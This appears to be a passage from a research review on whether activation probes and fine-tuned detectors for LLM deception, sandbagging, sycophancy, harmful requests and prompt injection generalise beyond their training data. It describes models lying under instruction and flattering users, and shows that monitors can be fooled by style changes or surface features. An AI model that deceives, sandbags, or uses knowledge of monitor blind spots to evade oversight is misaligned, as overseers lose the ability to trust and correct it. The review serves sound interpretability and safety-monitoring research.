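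An independent replication of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained separate probes on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, using five Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 over 30 tests in which the training and test datasets differed. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging answers backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52, so performance was close to chance even without that reversal.

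The small models were reading responses written by the original 70-billion-parameter model, so their activations may not contain anything about a decision to deceive. The datasets also differ in format, with free dialogue for role-play and multiple choice for sandbagging. Even on the smallest model, a probe trained on the sandbagging answers separated them almost perfectly, which suggests that they differ in some superficial way. The replication shows that probes can easily learn features of one dataset, but, as Ying and colleagues argue, failed transfer does not prove that there is no shared signal.

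Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, avoided the problem of borrowed text by getting models to lie in 12 settings, involving for example pressure from an employer, flattery of the user or false explanations of an answer. They then fine-tuned Gemma models to detect whether the assistant in a transcript had lied. Unlike probes, these detectors can adjust the model's own computation, which should make it easier to find a subtle signal. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the half of the lie types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on the other half. That was barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning, and more varied training data did not help. Surface resemblance predicted transfer better than the type of lie did. For instance, a detector trained on one kind of denied ability also worked on feigned weakness at chess,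 but training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

Some of this failure may come from the labels. About a quarter of them changed when a second model checked them, and Hopkins and colleagues suspect that some of the "lies" were reflexes or sincere statements by a persona. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 with simple prompting and no fine-tuning. Some of the lies may have been easy to detect, since the transcripts in some settings contain an explicit instruction to lie. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning taught the smaller models to recognise the settings and did little to improve their ability to recognise lying itself.

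### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Researchers can test this view more directly on harmful requests, because they can edit a request to make it harmless while keeping its form. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security*, after showing that such detectors fail badly on new data. They trained classifiers on the activations of seven models, at the last token of the prompt, to distinguish a collection of harmful requests from a collection of ordinary ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

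Classifiers trained on one harmful collection flagged between 0 and 43% of the requests in two others, AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only harmful requests. The classifier for Llama-3.1-70B, trained on ForbiddenQuestions, was 99.4% accurate on its own data but flagged only 0.4% of AdvBench. The equivalent classifier for the 8-billion-parameter Llama flagged 15.2%, so using a larger model did not help. One possible reason for the low rates is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while the ordinary collection, Alpaca, contains instructions. A classifier that separated them by sentence form would miss any harmful request phrased as an instruction.

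These figures may understate the signal's strength, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold. A shift in scores can sharply lower that accuracy without changing the ranking.

They also trained a naive Bayes classifier that uses only the words and short phrases in a prompt, and nothing from the model. Its accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. The activation classifiers may not have used the same words, but their 98% accuracy is no evidence that they detected anything deeper, because counting words is nearly as accurate.

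In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifier for Gemma-3-4B was 24.4% accurate on the rewritten AdvBench requests, which means it flagged about three quarters of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their sentence patterns, the false alarms mostly disappeared. The table gives the AdvBench results for classifiers trained with Alpaca as the ordinary collection.

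| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Harmless rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned instructional patterns. The classifiers also responded to individual words. They falsely flagged 40–80% of safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program).

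The drop after paraphrasing is less informative than it looks, because all the paraphrases are harmless and the earlier tests showed that these classifiers tend to call unfamiliar text harmless regardless of its content. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests as well would have shown whether the classifiers still recognised harm in unfamiliar wording.

### Could the probe have separated form from harm?

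In the training data for these experiments, every request in the AdvBench style was harmful and every example from Alpaca was harmless, so style predicted the labels as well as harm did. The rewrites were the first examples in which the AdvBench style and harm did not occur together. The experiments therefore show that a classifier relies heavily on form when nothing in training discourages it, but not that activations lack a usable signal of harm. Even these classifiers did not rely on form alone, since they classified about a quarter of the rewrites as harmless after a change of only a few words.

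Wang and colleagues themselves found that three of the models, when asked directly, classified 96.5–100% of the requests correctly, including those in AdvBench and HarmBench. To use this ability, David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed the user's text with a short instruction to classify the message and took the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised AUROC by up to about 4 points, averaged over unseen collections. An instruction to sort messages into "A" and "B", as meaningless labels, worked about as well as one that named malicious and benign, so they do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

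Changing the training data is a more direct test. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) does this for AI agents that read emails and files. In the usual training data, the positive examples come from just after the agent has read an attacker's planted instructions, and the negative examples from other points in the same conversations. A classifier given no activations, only seven numbers describing text lengths and the position in the conversation, reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98.

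Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the attack, and with a harmless notice in the attacker's formatting. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean moments and 98% of the harmless notices. Adding examples of both kinds to the training data as negatives cut those figures to 17% and 11%, and the retrained probes still caught nearly all the plain-text attacks. Most of the false alarms therefore came from training data that let the probes rely on position and formatting. In applications that were absent from training, false alarms stayed low, but the retrained probes caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

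Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found similarly mixed results with XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. Probes trained on XSTest had AUROCs of 0.88–0.93 on kinds of prompt they had not seen, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote using a different method, the same probes fell to 0.67–0.84 and the text classifier to 0.64. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that only sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Controlling for vocabulary clearly made the probes respond to more than individual words, but they still responded partly to the appearance of harm.

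For lie detection, von Klinski and colleagues likewise call for training data in which truth does not correlate with confounding concepts. Such data is harder to build for lies than for harmful requests, because an experimenter can rewrite a request to make it harmless but cannot edit a model's intent.

### Two thousand deception probes

The most systematic evidence on deception comes from Natarajan and colleagues, who trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the instruction pair, the facts in the training statements, the tokens they averaged over and the layer, then measured how much each choice affected AUROC on three deception datasets. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance and the training facts for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. One of the 12 training sets contained no facts, only chat formatting tokens.

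These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The prompts ranged from "Always tell lies" to instructions for white lies, bluffs and forgeries, while the training facts were all short statements. Full conversations on varied topics might have given the training text a larger share. But the contrast is large enough to show that the subject of the statements matters little in this setup.

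The result supports both sides. If it hardly matters whether a probe is trained on statements about causes or about quantities, the probe picks up a signal shared across subjects, as the transfer from facts to insider trading suggested. That signal could be either deceptive intent or the wording of the instruction, since the subject of the statements would matter equally little in both cases. But if the choice of instruction matters this much, probes trained on white lies and on forgeries do not all use the same signal.

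Most of the evidence that types of deception differ comes from the full set of ten test datasets, three of which also supplied the examples for the variance analysis. The standard instruction pair gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single pair, chosen on separate examples, gave 0.721. The mean rose to 0.797 when Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset from those aimed at particular types of deception.

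AUROC rose most, from 0.374 to 0.697, on MASK questions that pressure a model to lie about facts it knows. The better probe came from a pair about giving the convenient answer even if it is inaccurate. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about software faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but one trained on overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may flag honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, while the other responds more to whether the statement is correct. If so, the two probes differ in accuracy and also respond to different features.

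Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe by its performance on the test data itself. With so many candidates, the best score is partly luck, so the 0.797 does not estimate how well matched probes would work in use. To check for luck, they chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore largely real, but finding the best one required labelled examples of deception from the same dataset, whereas someone watching for a new kind of deception would have to choose a probe from a description of it.

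A second check came closer to that situation. Natarajan and colleagues built a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types of deception, with new wording for the instructions. The probe aimed at a given type ranked in the top three on its own dataset in 8 of 16 cases, where chance would give about three. It beat the standard probe in 12 of 16. These results are evidence that the types of deception differ in ways a probe can use, but they only modestly support the abstract's claim that the higher ceiling is achievable in advance. The model was also following instructions to deceive in every case, so a probe may have detected a familiar instruction in new words.

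The 16 types also overlap a good deal. The probes fell into four groups based on how closely their scores agreed. One group contained evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85, while the probe for counterfeit evidence was not grouped with any other. Many of the probes did well on the synthetic evasion, hoax and forgery data. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes partly capture a common deceptive intent. The results therefore fit a few broad signals better than a single signal or a separate one for each type.

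A less prominent result supports the task-specific view at least as strongly. Probes trained directly on each of the ten datasets reached an AUROC of 0.993 or more on nine of them. The gap between these probes and the matched probes, which reached 0.797, is much larger than the gap between the matched probes and the standard one. Training on an instruction pair, even a well-chosen one, therefore misses most of what makes these datasets easy to separate. The missing signal could be a finer distinction between kinds of deception or quirks of how researchers collected each dataset.

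## The case that shared and specific signals coexist

Some probes trained on number comparisons also work on Spanish vocabulary, while others fail when the word "not" is added to a statement. Ying and colleagues argue that a single model can produce both results because its activations contain truth directions at every level of generality. Some directions separate true from false in every domain, some in a few domains and some in only one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

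A linear probe's single weight vector mixes all the directions that help on the training data, so neither poor nor good transfer rules out that general and specific directions coexist. Ying and colleagues therefore try to isolate the individual directions.

The hypothesis is easy to satisfy, though. With thousands of coordinates and often only a few thousand examples, almost any dataset will have some feature that predicts its own labels but not those of other datasets, so finding specific directions is unsurprising. It is less clear whether a general direction exists alongside them, and whether the specific ones are related to truth at all.

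### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote four sets of about 1,200 short claims each: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical (what follows from two conditionals) and fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring). Half of each set was false. Gemini made the false versions by adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name, so that no single kind of edit would identify them. A fifth set contained 4,000 verdicts on whether a described action is wrong.

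Ying and colleagues added two sets of lies. For the sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an answer the user favoured and an invented biography describing the user as, for example, a Stanford physics professor. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident or correct to begin with.

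The other set pairs true and false statements with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues call this set expectation-inverted because a true statement violates what the user asked for, and they count the true statements as lies.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, with an AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical claims, for instance. The same probes scored about 0.55 on the two sets of lies, where chance is 0.5. Probes trained on the lies also failed on the ordinary claims, and those trained on the expectation-inverted set tended to rank these claims backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

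The expectation-inverted result is less damaging than it seems. Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, a true statement is not a lie whatever the prompt requests, so on this set a perfect detector of falsehood would have an AUROC of 0 and a perfect detector of broken expectations would have an AUROC of 1. The actual AUROC of 0.55 fits a detector that responds to both, or to neither.

The sycophancy result is more worrying for anyone who wants a lie detector, but its data are also hard to interpret. The model agrees with the user in every example. The user favours the answer the model already believes in the honest examples and a different answer in the deceptive ones, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect whether the user is wrong instead of whether the model is lying. The reply is also mostly a fixed phrase ("I believe the best answer is") followed by one letter, which leaves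 a probe for factual claims little text to classify.

### What a pooled probe can show

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe. They take this as confirmation that general directions exist and that the single-domain probes had failed to find them.

Ying and colleagues tested the pooled probe on new examples from the domains it was trained on. Like the summed probe of Azizian and colleagues, it may therefore not need a shared signal. Suppose that lies and honest answers differ only in the first coordinate in domain A (+1 against −1), and only in the second in domain B. A probe with the direction (1, 1) separates them perfectly in both, so it counts as domain-general for A and B, even though it is the sum of two domain-specific directions. In a domain C where they differ only in the third coordinate,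 the same probe gives every response a score of 0. Only tests on domains left out of training can show that a probe is such a sum, and with few training domains there may be no way to identify the general direction.

The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared signal, because a probe trained only on definitions cannot have learned a separate direction for ethics. The word "not" might explain some of this transfer, since it appears more often in false claims in four of the five sets. But it can't explain transfer to the ethical verdicts, where "This is not wrong" is true of some actions and false of others.

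### Comparing directions by what they do to the data

Low cosine similarity between probes was one of the main arguments for separate truth directions. Ying and colleagues think the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure, because it counts every coordinate equally while activations vary along relatively few directions. Two probes can differ wildly along directions where the activations barely move, without this affecting how they rank responses. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together:

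cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

They call this Mahalanobis cosine similarity. wᵀΣw is the variance of a probe's scores, and the whole expression is the ordinary correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same responses.

Two probes can rank responses almost identically even when the plain cosine between their directions makes them seem like opposites. Suppose their directions are (1, 10) and (1, −10), in data where the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01. The plain cosine is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, but the cosine weighted by these variances is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = +0.98.

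For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a probe trained on the first and a probe trained on the second, weighted by the second dataset's covariance. A linear fit on this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, including pairs with excellent transfer.

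Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) repeated the comparison in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, using three models, several layers and 24 datasets that also covered gender classification and ordinary language tasks. R² was at least 0.93 throughout for the Mahalanobis cosine, but fell as low as 0.06 for the plain cosine.

They also explain why the relation is so nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally common and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, then

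AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the target domain is also one that a good probe can separate easily, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, and the two bends nearly cancel.

| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The measure cannot forecast whether a detector will work in a new domain, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled data from that domain, and anyone with such data can measure the AUROC directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that methods that learn without labels might eventually provide the probe. They also show that the single straight line no longer fits when one class is much rarer than the other, as misbehaviour usually is in practice.

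A high weighted cosine also does not prove that two probes use the same feature, because their scores would correlate just as well if they used different features that occur together in the target data.

### Erasing directions one at a time

For more direct evidence, Ying and colleagues turned to concept erasure, which removes from the activations the directions that predict a label, to see what still works without them. Their procedure builds on one from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier with weights w and removes that direction from every activation vector x:

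x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

The old classifier now gives every example the same score. Other directions usually predict the label too, so the procedure trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used this method to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85%. This kind of erasure is therefore weak evidence about non-linear signals.

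Ying and colleagues run the procedure in two stages. In the first, they train on all domains together and extract five perpendicular directions. The best of these classified between 85% (logical claims) and 100% (insider trading) of examples correctly, and the others also did well across the domains. They then repeat this with smaller groups of domains to remove directions that only some domains share. In the second stage, they extract four directions for each domain from what is left. Most of these were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

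The result is evidence that the activations contain both shared and specific directions, at least as judged by which labels they predict. But a single signal can produce more than one such direction. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, x₁ = t + n and x₂ = n, where t is +1 for true and −1 for false, and n is noise. A classifier can recover t perfectly from x₁ − x₂. Removing that direction leaves a component proportional to x₁ + x₂ = t + 2n, which still predicts truth better than chance if the noise is modest, so the procedure finds two perpendicular truth directions in data with only one truth signal.

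Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, introduced a method that avoids this mistake. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation, and they derived the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. In the example, this edit subtracts t from x₁ and leaves (n, n), which is pure noise. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no label, the edit removes at most one direction once the data have been rescaled to vary equally in every direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection removed gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of the older procedure. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the older procedure is not ideal for erasure, and say they use it because it yields many accurate directions.

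The leftover directions may also have little to do with truth. If Gemini's false claims about fiction share a verbal habit that its other false claims lack, the second stage will identify that habit as a fiction-specific truth direction. Ying and colleagues mention that model-written claims may contain such features. This problem is less likely for the five general directions, since the same habit would have to appear in every dataset, but they may be sums of the kind described above.

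### Directions that some domains share

Ying and colleagues looked for directions shared by some domains but not all. They used LEACE to erase the truth signal of one domain at a time, then retrained probes on the edited activations and tested them on every domain. Performance on the erased domain fell to chance. Probes for the other domains still separated true from false examples in their own domains almost perfectly, so none of them depended on the erased direction.

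After an erasure, however, a probe would transfer to only some of the domains where it had worked before and fail completely in others. Which ones failed depended on both the erased domain and the training domain. This supports the hypothesis better than the leftover directions do, because a quirk of one dataset could explain why a probe still works on that dataset, but not why it still transfers to two others and no longer to a third.

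Gemini wrote four of the five sets from similar instructions, so a direction common to those four might reflect quirks in how Gemini writes falsehoods.

Ying and colleagues also estimate how much of the signal each combination of domains shares. They assume that a probe's AUROC above chance is the sum of its reliance on each set of directions common to its training and test domains, and they look for the sparsest solution that fits the transfer scores before and after erasure. Sets of directions common to three to six domains contributed the most, while a direction common to all domains and directions specific to one contributed little.

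They say that this validates the hypothesis mathematically, which is too strong. AUROC doesn't add up like this, since it can't exceed 1 however many useful directions a probe has. The sum also can't go below zero, so the model can't represent a reversed ranking. The calculation is a reasonable summary of the pattern, which does look more like a patchwork than like two separate layers of general and specific signals.

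### How post-training moves sycophancy away

A domain's position on the spectrum can vary between versions of a model. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which lack the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. The truth and sycophancy probes also had more similar directions in the base models.

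Ying and colleagues conclude that this later training, known as post-training, moves the direction for sycophantic lying away from the directions for other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. The comparison doesn't test that explanation, since post-training changes many things at once and the shift in directions could be a result of the flattery. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. If the finding is correct, further training could weaken a detector by separating a kind of lie from the signal the detector uses.

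### Steering with general and specific directions

To check whether such directions affect a model's answers, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama while it considered 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

before and after the intervention. The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average. The one general direction lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second.

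The effects were larger (about +0.10 and −0.11) where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. The directions therefore mostly strengthened or weakened knowledge the model was already using, and seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one. The helpful directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

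Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the test favours the specific directions, because it contains only factual questions and many of those directions came from factual datasets. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. Consistent with this, the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The second explanation is that the general direction is just a blend of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the model's output. A general probe would then be useful for monitoring but not for controlling what the model says.

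The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A test on sycophantic answers would help, because if the first explanation is right, the direction that did harm on factual questions might be useful there. The effects are also small, and the experiment involved only one general direction. Still, the blend explanation would be a problem for the hypothesis, because it implies that the probe builds the general end of the spectrum by combining parts, like (1, 1) in the example above.

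### A shared subspace that training overlooks

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* gives firmer support to the claim that probes can miss a signal available to them. Yoo and Skapars keep the training examples the same and change only which parts of the activations the probe may use. An ordinary probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.706 on the insider trader's reports to its manager.

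They then described each activation by the first 100 principal components of the role-play data. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset, and stopped when the gain fell below 0.001. They fitted the probe's weights only to the role-play data. The search selected 8 to 15 components, depending on the test dataset. On reports not used in the selection, the probe using these components had an AUROC of 0.929.

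So the role-play data contained the signal needed for transfer, but ordinary training gave too much weight to other features. Ying and colleagues predicted this for cases of poor transfer. This result is also a cleaner demonstration than the pooled probe, because none of the weights came from the test domain.

The selection used labels from the test domain, so 0.929 shows what is possible with role-play data, not what a monitor could expect. Yoo and Skapars also tried other ways of choosing components. Choosing those with the most variance worked much less well on the trader's reports. Choosing those the role-play probe weighted most heavily was no better than using the full activations, which suggests that the probe relies most on the features that don't transfer. Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the test dataset worked for the reports, but did worse than the search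 on the trader's answers to the manager's questions about inside information. A component that separates the classes well in the new domain can still be a poor choice if its relation to deception was different in the role-play data.

The language model that judged the components was better at choosing them. It rated each one from 1 to 10, and its highest rating was 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got a 6 in two separate runs. A probe using these had an AUROC of 0.881 on the reports, without any information from that dataset. The useful components tended to have more abstract descriptions, while the descriptions of those the ordinary probe relied on were about surface features of the role-play scenarios.

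The search chose largely different components for different test datasets, and only five appeared in more than one selection. This result is expected if the datasets share some directions but not others. The evidence is weak, though, because several sets of components may work about equally well and the search returns only one. The study covers a single model and a single training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the model uses any of these components.

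### Many weak features and a change of style

Kumar (2026) reaches a similar view in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, based on probes that failed when the style of the text changed. The probes were trained on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. An online summary of the paper (Papernotes, 2026) lists eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm, and gives an average AUROC across them of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest.

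Kumar then added text in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The averages rose to 0.979 and 0.983. Unlike Ying and colleagues' pooled probe, Kumar's was tested on styles absent from its training data, so it can't have simply added up a separate direction for each style. A signal that works across styles was evidently available, and the larger model's worse performance came from narrow training data, not its size.

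Kumar found no set of directions in any domain that stood out from chance. Probes restricted to one dimension had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, but those with five or more dimensions recovered the deception signal. Kumar concludes that deception has no single direction, and that probes combine many features, each too weak to pass a significance test on its own.

Weak features can add up. If 25 independent features of equal strength have bell-shaped scores and each gives an AUROC of 0.64, together they give 0.96. But the one-dimensional result does not rule out a single deception direction. Papernotes describes the restriction as keeping only the leading principal components, and the direction of greatest variance need not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. The unrestricted probe that scored 0.998 is itself a single direction. The comparison shows that this direction does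 not line up with the largest source of variation in the data.

Kumar also found that the probes do not merely measure the model's uncertainty about its next word, since removing that factor from their scores lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

A simpler confound remains because the two classes have different system prompts. Papernotes reports that in 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples in the main dataset, the model answered correctly even though the prompt told it to lie. A detector that responded only to actual lies would, on average, score these correct answers no higher than honest ones, giving an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.86. The probes reached 0.998 or more, so they must have been responding to the instruction, or to an intention to follow it that was present even when the model answered correctly. The signal that survived the change of style may also reflect that instruction or intention.

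## What invariance theory says about learning the shared signal

Kumar's probes generalised to unfamiliar writing styles once their training data covered four others. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have theories about when varied training data should have this effect, and most of these theories are older than deception probes. They share the idea that a relation which stays the same across several known domains is more likely to hold in a new domain than one which varies, even if the varying one predicts better on average.

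### Keeping the relations that hold everywhere

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure for finding causes. They consider an outcome Y and a list of possible predictors X, measured in several domains (this literature calls them environments). They assume that some subset of the predictors satisfies

Y = γ · X + ε

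in every domain. The coefficients γ are the same everywhere and are zero for predictors outside the subset. The noise ε is independent of the predictors in the subset and has the same distribution everywhere. The predictors themselves may be distributed differently in each domain. The direct causes of Y form such a subset, provided that nothing interferes with Y itself, but indirect causes or an incomplete list of causes may not.

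The procedure tests every subset of predictors for a stable relation to Y and reports only the predictors that appear in all the subsets that pass. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene varied more when researchers had knocked out other genes, so the empty subset failed. Once Peters and colleagues took a second gene's activity into account, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing that gene passed. The procedure is cautious by design, so if the domains are too alike and many subsets pass with little in common, it reports few predictors or none.

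The procedure doesn't suit activations because the number of subsets doubles with every extra variable, and a model can have thousands of coordinates. It also selects from predefined variables, whereas a feature such as intent to deceive, if it exists, is probably spread over many coordinates.

### Learning the features as well

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues tried to learn the stable features from raw data. Their standard example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. If 80% of cows stand on green pasture in one country's photographs and 90% do in another's, a green background predicts "cow" in both, but not equally well. That difference suggests that the background isn't part of what makes an animal a cow.

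They express this as a constrained problem:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to w being a best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training domain e

Here Φ turns an input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w, and Rₑ is the average loss in domain e. The constraint requires a single w to minimise the loss on these features in every domain. For the usual loss functions, this holds when the average label for a given value of the features is the same in every domain where that value occurs, even if the value is more common in some domains than in others. Useless features can also satisfy the constraint, so the sum of losses is still needed.

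The constraint is hard to impose exactly because checking it requires solving another minimisation problem in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

In this version Φ outputs the final score, so for a linear probe it is the score s. The w, previously a classifier, is now a dummy number, fixed at 1, that multiplies every score. It is not the probe's weight vector. The gradient ∇_w measures how fast the loss in domain e would change if all the scores were scaled up or down slightly, and it is zero when no small rescaling would reduce the loss. The constant λ sets how heavily this gradient penalty counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training, which minimises the total loss.

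### Two cues, one of them unreliable

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced that test to two yes-or-no cues, A and B. In a lie detector, cue A might be a trace of lying itself and cue B the wording of the system prompt.

| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | New domain |
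|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A is right | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Cue B is right | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Suppose that lies and honest answers are equally common, that the two training domains are the same size, and that the cues make their mistakes independently. Ordinary training pools the domains, and in the pooled data cue B is right 85% of the time. The best weight for each cue is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for A and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for B. B outweighs A whenever they disagree, so the classifier always follows B. It is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the new domain. Kamath and colleagues calculate a squared-error loss of 0.985 in that domain, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

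The invariance condition excludes cue B, as a simple calculation shows. Let Y and both cues be +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer, and let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient in the penalty is the average of (Φ − Y)Φ. If the score Φ is c times cue B, the gradient is c(c − 0.8) in the first domain and c(c − 0.6) in the second, because the average of B × Y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the second. Only c = 0 makes both gradients zero. If the score is c times cue A, the gradient is c(c − 0.5) in both domains, so c = 0.5 also makes it zero in both. Kamath and colleagues show that only two predictors satisfy the exact condition: one that relies on A alone, which has the lower loss, and one that always outputs zero.

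The penalty has to be quite strong to have this effect. B's best compromise is c = 0.7, which gives a total loss of 0.51 over the two domains and squared gradients that sum to only 0.0098. A's total loss is 0.75. Relying on A therefore beats relying on B only if λ exceeds about 24.5.

In domains like the two in training, a detector that relies on A is right 75% of the time, compared with 85% for one that relies on B. In a mixture of familiar and reversed domains, A is the better choice only when more than 2 in 15 cases come from reversed ones. B is better for someone who expects only familiar kinds of lie. Holding out one of the two training domains wouldn't reveal that B fails in reversed domains, since B is right at least 80% of the time in whichever one is left out.

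On the coloured digits, Arjovsky and colleagues' networks behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Networks trained the ordinary way scored 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the reversed one, while those trained with the penalty scored 70.8% and 66.9%. Networks that saw the digits in grey, and so couldn't use colour, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. However, the original experiment chose the penalised networks' settings partly by their accuracy in the reversed domain, as Kamath and colleagues point out, and nobody choosing a lie detector's settings would know its accuracy on a new kind of lie.

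### Other objectives for several domains

Risk extrapolation tries to make the loss equal in every training domain. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, reason that differences between the training domains may reappear in exaggerated form later. The simpler of their two versions minimises

β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + (R₁ + … + Rₘ)

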